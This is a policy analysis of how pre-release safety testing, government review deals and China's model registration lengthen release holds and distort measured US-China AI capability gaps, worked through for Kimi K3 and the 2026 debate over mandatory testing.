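Some companies have promised to test their models and add safeguards before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks that set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not. A framework doesn't always delay a release. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its release decisions.

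Companies can also change their policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Some of the new policies depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to other developers.

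Such a policy could shorten a leader's hold when a rival is close behind, which is also when a difference of a few weeks is most likely to change which company appears to be ahead. A hold measured when the leader was well ahead may therefore be a poor predictor of how long its next hold will last.

But a weaker commitment to pause doesn't always lead to a shorter hold. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in autumn 2026, after weakening its commitment.

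### Agreements and laws that cover only some developers

Government arrangements add to the differences between developers. As of May 2026, Meta and the main Chinese developers had no testing agreement with CAISI and had not signed the EU's Code of Practice.

The American review framework exempts open-weight models, and the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy helps the biggest companies. Those companies may know more about how to pass a review, but they are also the most likely to submit a model and wait for the result.

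American state laws probably add less delay. The Future of Life Institute summarises laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The provisions the institute quotes set no minimum testing time, so a company that already publishes a system card at launch may need little extra time to comply.

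The clearest delay to an American release is the wait of up to 13 days for GPT-5.6, which followed a request from the government. A Chinese developer would not have faced that request, but it might have spent the time on something else.

### Why ability thresholds reach the leader first

Many safety rules require extra work only once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Even if such a rule covers every developer, the leader has to comply first. Mythos Preview, for example, could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, for under $50 in some runs. Anthropic therefore needed stronger cyber safeguards before developers with less capable models did.

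Thresholds also affect some leading American companies before others. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4.7 would help people make known biological weapons, so it required stronger protections. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology, and Meta found that Muse Spark needed safeguards to reduce its biological and chemical risk to an acceptable level. Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its threshold for such weapons, so it had less reason to delay its release to add biological safeguards. Each company defines its thresholds differently, so these decisions can't be used to rank the models.

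A threshold distorts the measured lead if it delays the leader and the follower by different amounts. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and needs two months to build safeguards. If the follower later needs two months as well, the measured lead is still seven months. If the follower can copy published methods and finish in two weeks, the measured lead is about five and a half months.

A testing rule that applies only to the most capable models of the day has a larger effect on the measured lead. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old level, seven months later, that level may no longer count as the frontier, in which case the follower can release at once.

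| Rule | Capability lead | Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, same work for both | 7 months | 2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| Fixed threshold, follower copies the safeguards | 7 months | 2 months | 0.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Only the most capable models of the day | 7 months | 2 months | 0 | 5 months |

The American framework reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, so its threshold seems to move with the frontier. The EU's computing threshold is fixed unless the Commission changes it, so trailing developers also reach it as they train larger models.

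### Registration in China

China's registration system is the best evidence against the simple view that American developers are cautious and Chinese developers are hasty. Article 17 of China's main rules for generative AI, which date from July 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots and image generators offered to the public.

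Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, used official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers to study the system in 2024 (*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). Companies usually start by registering an algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is public-facing, the regulator then asks for a second, much harder filing for the model itself.

For this second filing, the company submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so officials can test the model before launch. If the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is not satisfied, the company has to fine-tune the model and try again. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, but a company can be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

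Chinese officials seem to care most about the content of a model's answers. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces a Chinese technical standard that requires companies to assess safety and submit a report with their filing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a version that names more than 30 risks. These include risks familiar in other countries, such as bias and leaks of personal information, as well as risks in how a model answers questions about Chinese politics and history.

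Testing a model's political answers is different from testing whether it could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers these frontier risks. But a delay to adjust a model's political answers affects a measured lead just as much as a delay for safety testing.

### Registration or permission

Scholars disagree about how much power the regulator has. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang as saying that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, another specialist on Chinese AI policy, says officials treat registration more like a licence because they can withhold acceptance until they are satisfied.

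The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since officials test those products and can keep them offline. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also warns that the regulator may take down unfiled services, especially ones with many users. But the process varied between companies and changed often, so interviews from 2024 may not describe every filing in 2026.

The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) puts the total at 796 services by the end of February 2026. That is roughly 34 more a month, if the two counts cover the same kind of filing. The regulator doesn't publish how long these services waited or how many applications are still pending.

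### How long registration takes

There appears to be no official figure for how long the whole process takes. AppInChina, a company that helps businesses comply with Chinese rules, says in *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* that the algorithm filing typically takes up to 40 working days (eight weeks). Tech Jacks Solutions gives two to more than five months for the same type of filing. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that the review before launch takes two to four months.

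None of these estimates is backed by a published sample of filing and approval dates. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-to-four-month review would hide 2.3 to 4.7 points of progress if it delayed a model's first release by its full length. But the delay may be shorter, because a company can do other launch work during the review, as it can during safety tests.

Release dates also suggest that not every new version waits for a full review. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025 and GLM-4.6 on 30 September, 64 days later. A four-month review of GLM-4.6 would have had to start around the end of May, two months before GLM-4.5 came out. That is possible, but it is more likely that updates get a faster review or that Z.ai can publish weights without waiting for a review.

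Article 17 lets companies modify an existing filing, which might make updates quicker. A developer's first public chatbot could therefore be held much longer than its later models.

### Whether registration covers open weights

The Chinese rules apply to services for the public. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says they exempt research and development and other non-public activities. Staff can therefore use a model before its developer files for approval, and any wait that follows is part of the hold.

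According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, offering a model through an API or running one independently to provide a public service can require a filing. A company that builds a chatbot with someone else's downloaded weights may therefore have to make its own filing.

Publishing the weights is different because the developer need not provide a service. Article 17 doesn't mention publishing weights, and specialist accounts don't settle whether it requires a filing. The wording suggests that a developer can publish weights first and register its Chinese chatbot later, but regulators could still informally expect a filing.

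Developers also have a commercial reason to register early. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that public services in China may not use another company's unregistered foundation model. An unregistered model would therefore be of little use to Chinese businesses that wanted to build public products.

Beijing has so far tolerated very capable open-weight models. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases have continued. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that China allowed an open-weight release of Kimi K3.

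Even if registration delays a service in China, the model's hold may end before approval. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch overseas while they wait for approval at home. The delay in China would then not affect the measured lead, just as a delay only in Europe would not.

If the developer instead holds the model back everywhere until it is registered, each extra month of waiting makes the developer look a month further behind.

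### OpenAI's delay to its open-weight model

An open-weight release can't be undone, which can also justify a longer hold, as with GLM-5.3. This affects Chinese companies more often than American ones.

OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025 with its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had planned to release in June but postponed. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Altman attributed this first delay to an unexpected research result, so it wasn't for safety testing.

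The second delay was for safety reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman postponed a launch planned for the following week so that staff could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research for the model, said the standard was higher because "this one can't be deprecated."

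OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). If it would otherwise have come out between 14 and 18 July, the second delay lasted 18 to 22 days. Safety testing accounts for at most about three weeks of that delay, since OpenAI may have used some of the time for other work. The total hold was probably longer, but its start date isn't public.

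The delay had little effect on OpenAI's overall lead because its closed models were more capable. It matters more when comparing American and Chinese open-weight models. In December 2025, the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, was still the highest-ranked American open-weight model on one popular leaderboard, behind 22 Chinese releases. An analyst who measured the gap from its public release date would slightly overstate how far behind American open-weight developers were.

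### Estimates of the net difference

The only published figure for the difference in how long American and Chinese developers hold models before release seems to be scaling01's guess of about a month. The guess was a brief remark after the main analysis of Kimi K3, and scaling01 listed no holds or testing times to support it. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem but gives no figure.

The one-month guess covers only the part of a hold spent on safety testing. It doesn't subtract any time that Chinese developers spend on registration, and it doesn't include other American delays. For example, scaling01 separately suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty.

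Based on the known figures, either American or Chinese models could be held longer before release. If an American company held a model at the level of Mythos Preview for 105 days, as Anthropic did, and a Chinese company held its equivalent for 30, the measured American lead would be 75 days too small. If the American company held its model for 21 days and the Chinese company waited 60 days for registration, the measured lead would be 39 days too large.

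The first case seems more likely for models with dangerous cyber abilities, because the leading American companies have delayed several such releases and Chinese developers can probably publish weights without a long registration process. For more ordinary models, there is too little evidence to say which side holds them longer. A net difference of one month is reasonable to assume in a calculation, but nobody has measured it.

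## A worked correction for Kimi K3 and the American models of 2026

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was about one and a half months behind the best public American models on one index and about five months behind on another, the ECI. Correcting the ECI figure gives a gap of three to seven months. The range is wide because OpenAI and Moonshot AI do not appear to have published the dates the correction needs.

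### The dates

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, after a limited release on 26 June |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |

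The two dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's system card, and the date for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement. The other dates come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use and another 63 with selected partners before the public got Fable 5. Testing explains only part of this 105-day hold. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version was unlikely to damage the company's own systems, but this check came before most staff got the model, so it falls outside the hold. Anthropic then restricted the release mainly because of the model's hacking ability, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, did not require the restriction.

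Work on safeguards may not have taken up all of the 63 days with partners. Fable 5 was a new model and sold for less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so some of that time may have gone into training it and making it cheaper to run.

### One model, two gaps

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmark results into an index that runs from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 ranked third on it in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 measured the backward-looking gap on both this index and the ECI.

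| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first better American model | 1.2 months (Fable 5) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Time since the last leading model that was no better | 1.6 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Estimate between those two, based on scores | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

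The first row uses the earlier definition of the backward-looking gap, so the corrections below start from it. The trend lines give larger gaps because Kimi K3 was better than expected from the usual pace of Chinese progress. The 4.4-month gap on the ECI is close to four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI found between the two countries from 2023 to 2025.

scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's ECI score from a handful of early results, and got 155.5. Epoch AI's score in September was 157.3. That still puts Kimi K3 between the same two OpenAI models, so the first two rows don't change. But the new score is about halfway between them, which lowers the estimate in the third row from 5.3 months to 4.9.

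### Why the indexes disagree

In the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of the weight goes to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Kimi K3 is unusually good at coding. The Decoder reports that it ranked first in human preference for web page code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

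Artificial Analysis also chooses the weights of its benchmarks by hand and, unlike the ECI, doesn't adjust for how hard each one is. Training for popular tests, or on the outputs of stronger models, would also raise a model's score most on an index made largely of coding tasks.

However, the two indexes agree fairly well about Kimi K3 itself. scaling01 worked out a way to convert one score into the other. A model can't score above 100 on the Artificial Analysis index, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top. To allow for this, the conversion first turns the index score x into

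ln(x / (100 − x))

and then fits a straight line from that number to the ECI. It predicted an ECI score of 158.3 for Kimi K3, only one point above the score that Epoch AI later published.

Most of the disagreement concerns older American models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in Epoch AI's September data, so even if Kimi K3 had scored 158.3, GPT-5.4 Pro would still have beaten it and the gap would still be 4.4 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, no model older than Fable 5 ranked above Kimi K3.

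The gap on the ECI also depends heavily on OpenAI's Pro models, which are slower and more expensive than its standard ones. Without them, the first model to beat Kimi K3 would be GPT-5.5, from 23 April, and the gap would shrink from 4.4 months to 2.8. That change is larger than scaling01's one-month guess for safety testing.

The two indexes differ by 96 days, or 3.2 months, by the first method in the table. Correcting for a hold as long as Mythos Preview's 105 days would make about as much difference, but only if Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 almost as soon as its staff could use it. The choice of index therefore matters more than most plausible corrections for holds.

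### Correcting the backward-looking gap

Holding back Mythos Preview does not change the measured gap on the ECI, because Kimi K3 had not matched that model. The gap starts on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, a month before Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on the day its staff first used it, the gap would have started only nine days earlier. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 Sol does not affect the gap either, because the public already had several models better than Kimi K3.

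The correction needs two other holds, those of GPT-5.4 Pro and of Kimi K3:

capability lead = 4.4 months + GPT-5.4 Pro's hold − Kimi K3's hold.

Neither hold is public, so the table uses several possible values. The last two rows use the same holds as the two examples at the end of the comparison of American and Chinese developers.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's hold | Kimi K3's hold | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
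| 30 days | 30 days | 4.4 months |
| 60 days | 30 days | 5.4 months |
| 105 days | 30 days | 6.8 months |
| 21 days | 60 days | 3.1 months |

The 105-day case is possible but unlikely. It would mean that OpenAI's staff had GPT-5.4 Pro by 20 November 2025 and that the company then released two weaker models, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, while holding back the better one. The 60-day hold for Kimi K3 assumes a long wait for registration in China, which Moonshot AI may have been able to avoid by releasing the model abroad first. A corrected gap of four to five and a half months therefore seems most likely, though the evidence doesn't rule out three or seven months.

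Comparing open-weight with closed models also changes the end date, to the day the weights were published. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after it released the model as a service. If it kept to that date, the measured gap was 4.7 months.

Errors in the scores affect the measured gap about as much as the unknown holds do. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that interval, the first American model with a higher score would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the gap would be 7.1 months. At the top, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and the gap would be 2.8 months. This is only a rough check, because it treats the American scores as exact.

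On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, Mythos Preview's hold greatly affects the gap. The first public model to beat Kimi K3 there was Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff had been using a similar model, Mythos Preview, since 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5's release. Kimi K3's score was about a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's, so Mythos Preview would probably have beaten Kimi K3 too. Counting from 24 February gives a gap of 4.7 months before subtracting Kimi K3's hold. If that hold was 30 to 60 days, the corrected gap is 2.7 to 3.7 months, at least twice the measured 1.2 months.

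Holds can therefore explain much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up on the index where it looked closest to the frontier. This assumes that the February version of Mythos Preview was already better than Kimi K3, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

### Correcting the forward-looking gap

Mythos Preview's hold does matter for the forward-looking gap. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The forecast extends the trend of the best Chinese models to 161 ECI points.

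| Counting from | Gap to 7 March 2027 | Gap over the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | 12.4 months | 10.1 to 15.7 months |
| Restricted release, 7 April | 11.0 months | 8.7 to 14.4 months |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 8.9 months | 6.6 to 12.3 months |

Measuring from the start of internal use instead of Fable 5's release adds 3.5 months, which makes the gap 12.4 months. This is still not a capability lead, because the gap ends at the forecast public release of a Chinese model. If the Chinese developer's staff start using that model one or two months before its release, the gap falls to 11.4 or 10.4 months.

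The start date is also uncertain. Anthropic calls the 24 February version the "first early version", but most of the results in its system card come from the final one. If the model improved a lot in between, the ability that scaling01 scored may not have existed until shortly before 7 April. Counting from April and subtracting a two-month Chinese hold gives nine months. If the March forecast is right, the corrected gap is about 9 to 12 months. The forecast's uncertainty widens this to about 7 to 16 months.

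Fable 5 is also an imperfect stand-in for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's system card, the model behind Fable 5 scored 161.3 on AECI and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. scaling01's estimates on the public scale instead put Mythos Preview one point ahead. The uncertainty in both comparisons is larger than the difference.

The order matters because OpenAI may have given the public a comparable model first. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Fable 5 scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was about two points weaker than Fable 5 on this scale as well, the public had an equally good American model from 23 April. In a comparison between countries, the measured forward-looking gap would then be 10.4 months instead of 8.9, and Mythos Preview's hold would add only 58 days to it. If scaling01's order is right, the gap should still be counted from Fable 5's release.

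The forecast depends on which trend it extends. scaling01 also extended the trends of individual companies, and these forecasts have Moonshot AI reaching 161 points on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. Using Moonshot AI's own trend would shorten every gap in the table by about two and a half months, which is longer than the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its restricted release.

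The 90% range also does not include the uncertainty in the target of 161 points, which is scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview and has an interval of 158 to 166. If Chinese models improve by about 14 points a year, a target of 158 would make the date two and a half months earlier, and a target of 166 would make it more than four months later.

### Chinese models released since

Epoch AI's September data include two strong Chinese models released within a month after Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2, so neither passed Kimi K3's 157.3. Because they came out so soon after Kimi K3, their scores provide little evidence about a forecast for March.

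Kimi K3's score rose by almost two points between scaling01's calculation and Epoch AI's, but its gap to Fable 5 grew from 4.5 points to 5.2 in September. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together, so a rise in one model's score can't be compared with a fixed target of 161. Fable 5's own score was 160 when scaling01 wrote, 161.0 in a later set of Epoch AI's scores and 162.5 in September.

At 14 points a year, Chinese models would gain those 5.2 points in about four and a half months, reaching Fable 5's level around the end of November 2026. The date from scaling01 is later because it is based on the trend of all leading Chinese models, and Kimi K3 was ahead of that trend.

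By September, a Chinese model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on one cyber test. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes results from Anthropic's red team on 100 tasks that involve attacking compiled programs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GLM-5.2 never succeeded. With success rates this low, a few lucky attempts could account for much of the difference. But GLM-5.3 could clearly take full control of some programs, as Mythos Preview had done earlier, and Anthropic published the result less than six months after its partners got Mythos Preview.

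Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger challenge to the forecast. According to Willison (2026), Moonshot AI made it available in October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. By Raschka's December count, it was 93 days behind the frontier. That lag would mean it matched the best American models of late July or later, when Fable 5 had already been public for weeks. On Raschka's measure, a Chinese model therefore seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level several months before scaling01's date.

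This doesn't settle a forecast about the ECI, on which Chinese models have looked weaker than on other measures. Epoch AI's September data also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the March date now looks more likely to be too late than too early. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in late October, the gap was about 4.5 months from Fable 5's release and 8 months from first internal use, before subtracting Moonshot AI's own hold. An earlier catch-up would shrink both gaps but not the 3.5-month difference between them.

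### Which hold dates are available

Of the dates needed here, only Anthropic's 24 February is a published date of first internal use. Anthropic doesn't always give such dates as clearly. Its system card for Fable 5 describes problems found in 886 everyday staff uses of a nearly final version, but doesn't give the dates of those uses.

For some other models, we can use outside access to estimate the minimum time the developer had the model before release. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 for at least about six weeks, counting the month of government previews and the 13-day wait, if the government saw something close to the final version. No such minimum seems to be available for GPT-5.4 Pro or Kimi K3.

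Government bodies receive some relevant dates that the public doesn't see.

| Who receives it | What the date records | What it would show about the hold |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A developer's notice that a model has crossed the EU's computing threshold, or will | Roughly when training took place, usually before the hold began |
| CAISI and UK AISI | First access to a model for testing | The latest day on which the hold could have begun |
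| Cyberspace Administration of China | A company's filing for a public chatbot | The latest day on which the hold could have begun, if the filing covers that version |

Although none of these is the date when staff first used the model, several could narrow the range if officials published them after release, when the dates would reveal little about a company's current work. Not every developer gives officials all these dates. Moonshot AI, for example, has no testing agreement with CAISI.

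The most useful dates for Kimi K3 would be when OpenAI's staff first used GPT-5.4 Pro and when Moonshot AI's staff first used Kimi K3. Publishing both would replace the range of three to seven months with a single figure for that pair of models, though Kimi K3's score would still be uncertain.

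## The argument that rivals are only months behind

Opponents of mandatory AI testing in the United States often argue that the country's lead over China is too short to risk a delay. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Chinese developers are only N months behind.
2. A testing rule would cost American developers D months.
3. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.
4. Therefore, the government should reject the rule.

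If the lead is six months and the rule causes a three-month delay, the rule uses up half the lead. Few people who make the argument give a figure for the delay, and many don't give one for the lead either. They argue that each lost month makes China more likely to pull ahead, but rarely claim that a single rule would put it ahead at once.

### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, has made the argument most fully. On 8 June 2026, he said the United States could lose the AI race if it created "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes his reason: "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

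A year earlier, Sacks had given a smaller figure. Reuters' *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns* quotes him as telling a conference in June 2025 that China was "maybe" three to six months behind. By these estimates the American lead had grown, but he was still warning that the United States could lose it.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the argument without estimating the size of the lead. At a hearing in May 2025, he said the country "cannot allow regulation, even the supposedly benign kind, to choke innovation or adoption", according to Tampa Free Press' *US Warned*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called for licensing of advanced AI in 2023, also warned against regulation at that hearing. In remarks reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz said of the competition with China, "We cannot lose that race", and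 criticised Europe for requiring companies to get approval in advance.

Companies have used the argument too. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that AI companies objected to mandatory testing partly because Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirement. The claim about Chinese firms is only partly true, because China requires companies to register public chatbots.

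### The 90-day draft

The argument had its clearest effect on policy in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. Under the draft, developers could give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials had negotiated the wording for weeks and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

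The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). He reached the same conclusion as Sacks, who usually warns that the lead is small, but presented the lead as a success to protect.

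Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Kahn adds that Sacks feared the voluntary reviews would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make them mandatory. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reports that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order, but Musk denied responsibility.

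Competition with China may not have been the deciding reason. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Others in the industry questioned why the Treasury would lead work on software vulnerabilities, and whether the reviews would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments for their own tests. Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* cites four people who said the order was delayed partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

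The draft was also milder than some reports suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause from the leaked text that ruled out any compulsory licence or approval, although The Next Web calls the draft's 90-day review mandatory. A company that thought 90 days was too long could have declined to take part, but it might still have felt pressure to accept, as OpenAI may have done a month later with GPT-5.6.

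Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with a review period of up to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the system voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

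Sacks's statement makes it possible to estimate D for the rejected draft. If a 30-day review causes no delay, developers must have at least 30 days of other launch work to do during that time. A 90-day review that started on the same day would then delay the release by at most 60 days. Even if the lead shrank by the full 60 days, a country six to nine months ahead would still be about four to seven months ahead.

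This estimate leaves out any time a model spends with trusted partners after the review. But the delay would have affected few models if the draft had the same scope as the signed order. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying officials meant the signed order to cover only models with a large jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not small updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

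### Reactions to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases that summer strengthened the argument. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after an American export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GLM-5.2 drew wide praise for matching models like Opus 4.8 on tasks with many steps. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42% on 22 June, and that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, expected a Chinese model to match Fable 5 sooner than Musk's forecast of the first quarter.

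The timing may have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was. Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8, but nobody could use it that week. CAISI later put GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. The next day, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks noted that a Chinese model had for the first time topped Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models build web pages. He complained about bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios reads his comments as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

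Kimi K3's success isn't evidence of the harm such an approval rule would do, because Congress had not passed one. The government's delay of GPT-5.6 did not change Kimi K3's measured gap on the ECI. Web page code was also one of Kimi K3's strongest subjects, and the model was further behind on other measures.

Some of the American advantage also doesn't appear in model rankings. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the release to preserve resources for existing customers. A company with more chips could have continued to accept new subscribers.

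### Counting a testing delay twice

A testing rule can produce evidence that seems to show there is no time for testing. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and developers in both countries hold their models for one month before release. The measured lead is seven months. A new rule makes American developers hold their models for two more months, and the measured lead falls to five. American staff still get models at each level of ability almost seven months before Chinese staff do, but an opponent of the rule can point to the fall as proof that the United States is losing the race.

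The opponent might also subtract the delay twice. The five-month lead already reflects the two months of extra testing, so subtracting another two to get three is a mistake. The measured lead would stay at five months if the rule remained and return to seven if the government repealed it.

A release hold made Kimi K3 look closer than it was, though the hold was mostly Anthropic's own choice. Correcting for both companies' holds raised Kimi K3's gap on the Artificial Analysis index from 1.2 months to about three months.

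Adding such a correction to politicians' figures isn't always right. Sacks has not explained whether "six to nine months" compares public models or the best models inside each company. His figure is near the top of the published estimates for public models, so it may already allow for unreleased American models. Companies' own estimates have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek considered itself three to six months behind the best models, while CAISI's tests put the company's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

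Chinese developers may also have better models than the public knows about. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". If so, adjusting the measured lead only for the time American developers hold models before release would overstate the American lead.

### What a testing rule costs

People often treat a delay in release as if it were a loss of ability. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the 90-day draft, describe the objection to it fairly. A developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and someone could reasonably think the security benefit is small compared with "the compounding cost of slowing American AI development".

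Delays add up if each one slows work on the next model. A rule that affects only releases doesn't slow that work, except through some lost sales and feedback. If a company finishes models in January, April and July and waits three months to release each one, the public gets them in April, July and October, so the delay stays at three months.

The delay could grow if the government had too few reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If one model arrived every 15 days and the government could review only one at a time, taking 30 days for each, the sixth model would arrive on day 75 and wait 105 days, until day 180, for its review to finish. This would be less of a problem if the reviews covered only models with a large jump in ability.

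Rules that restrict internal use slow development more than rules that only delay public release. In November, Amodei suggested that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are uncertain medians from a forecasting model. A 90-day wait before public release could leave a company's research almost unaffected.

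Testing also costs money. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put METR's yearly budget at about $5 million and Apollo Research's at about $15 million, and assumed that OpenAI would have to spend $25 million to do similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. Alexander allowed another 1% for future rules such as outside audits.

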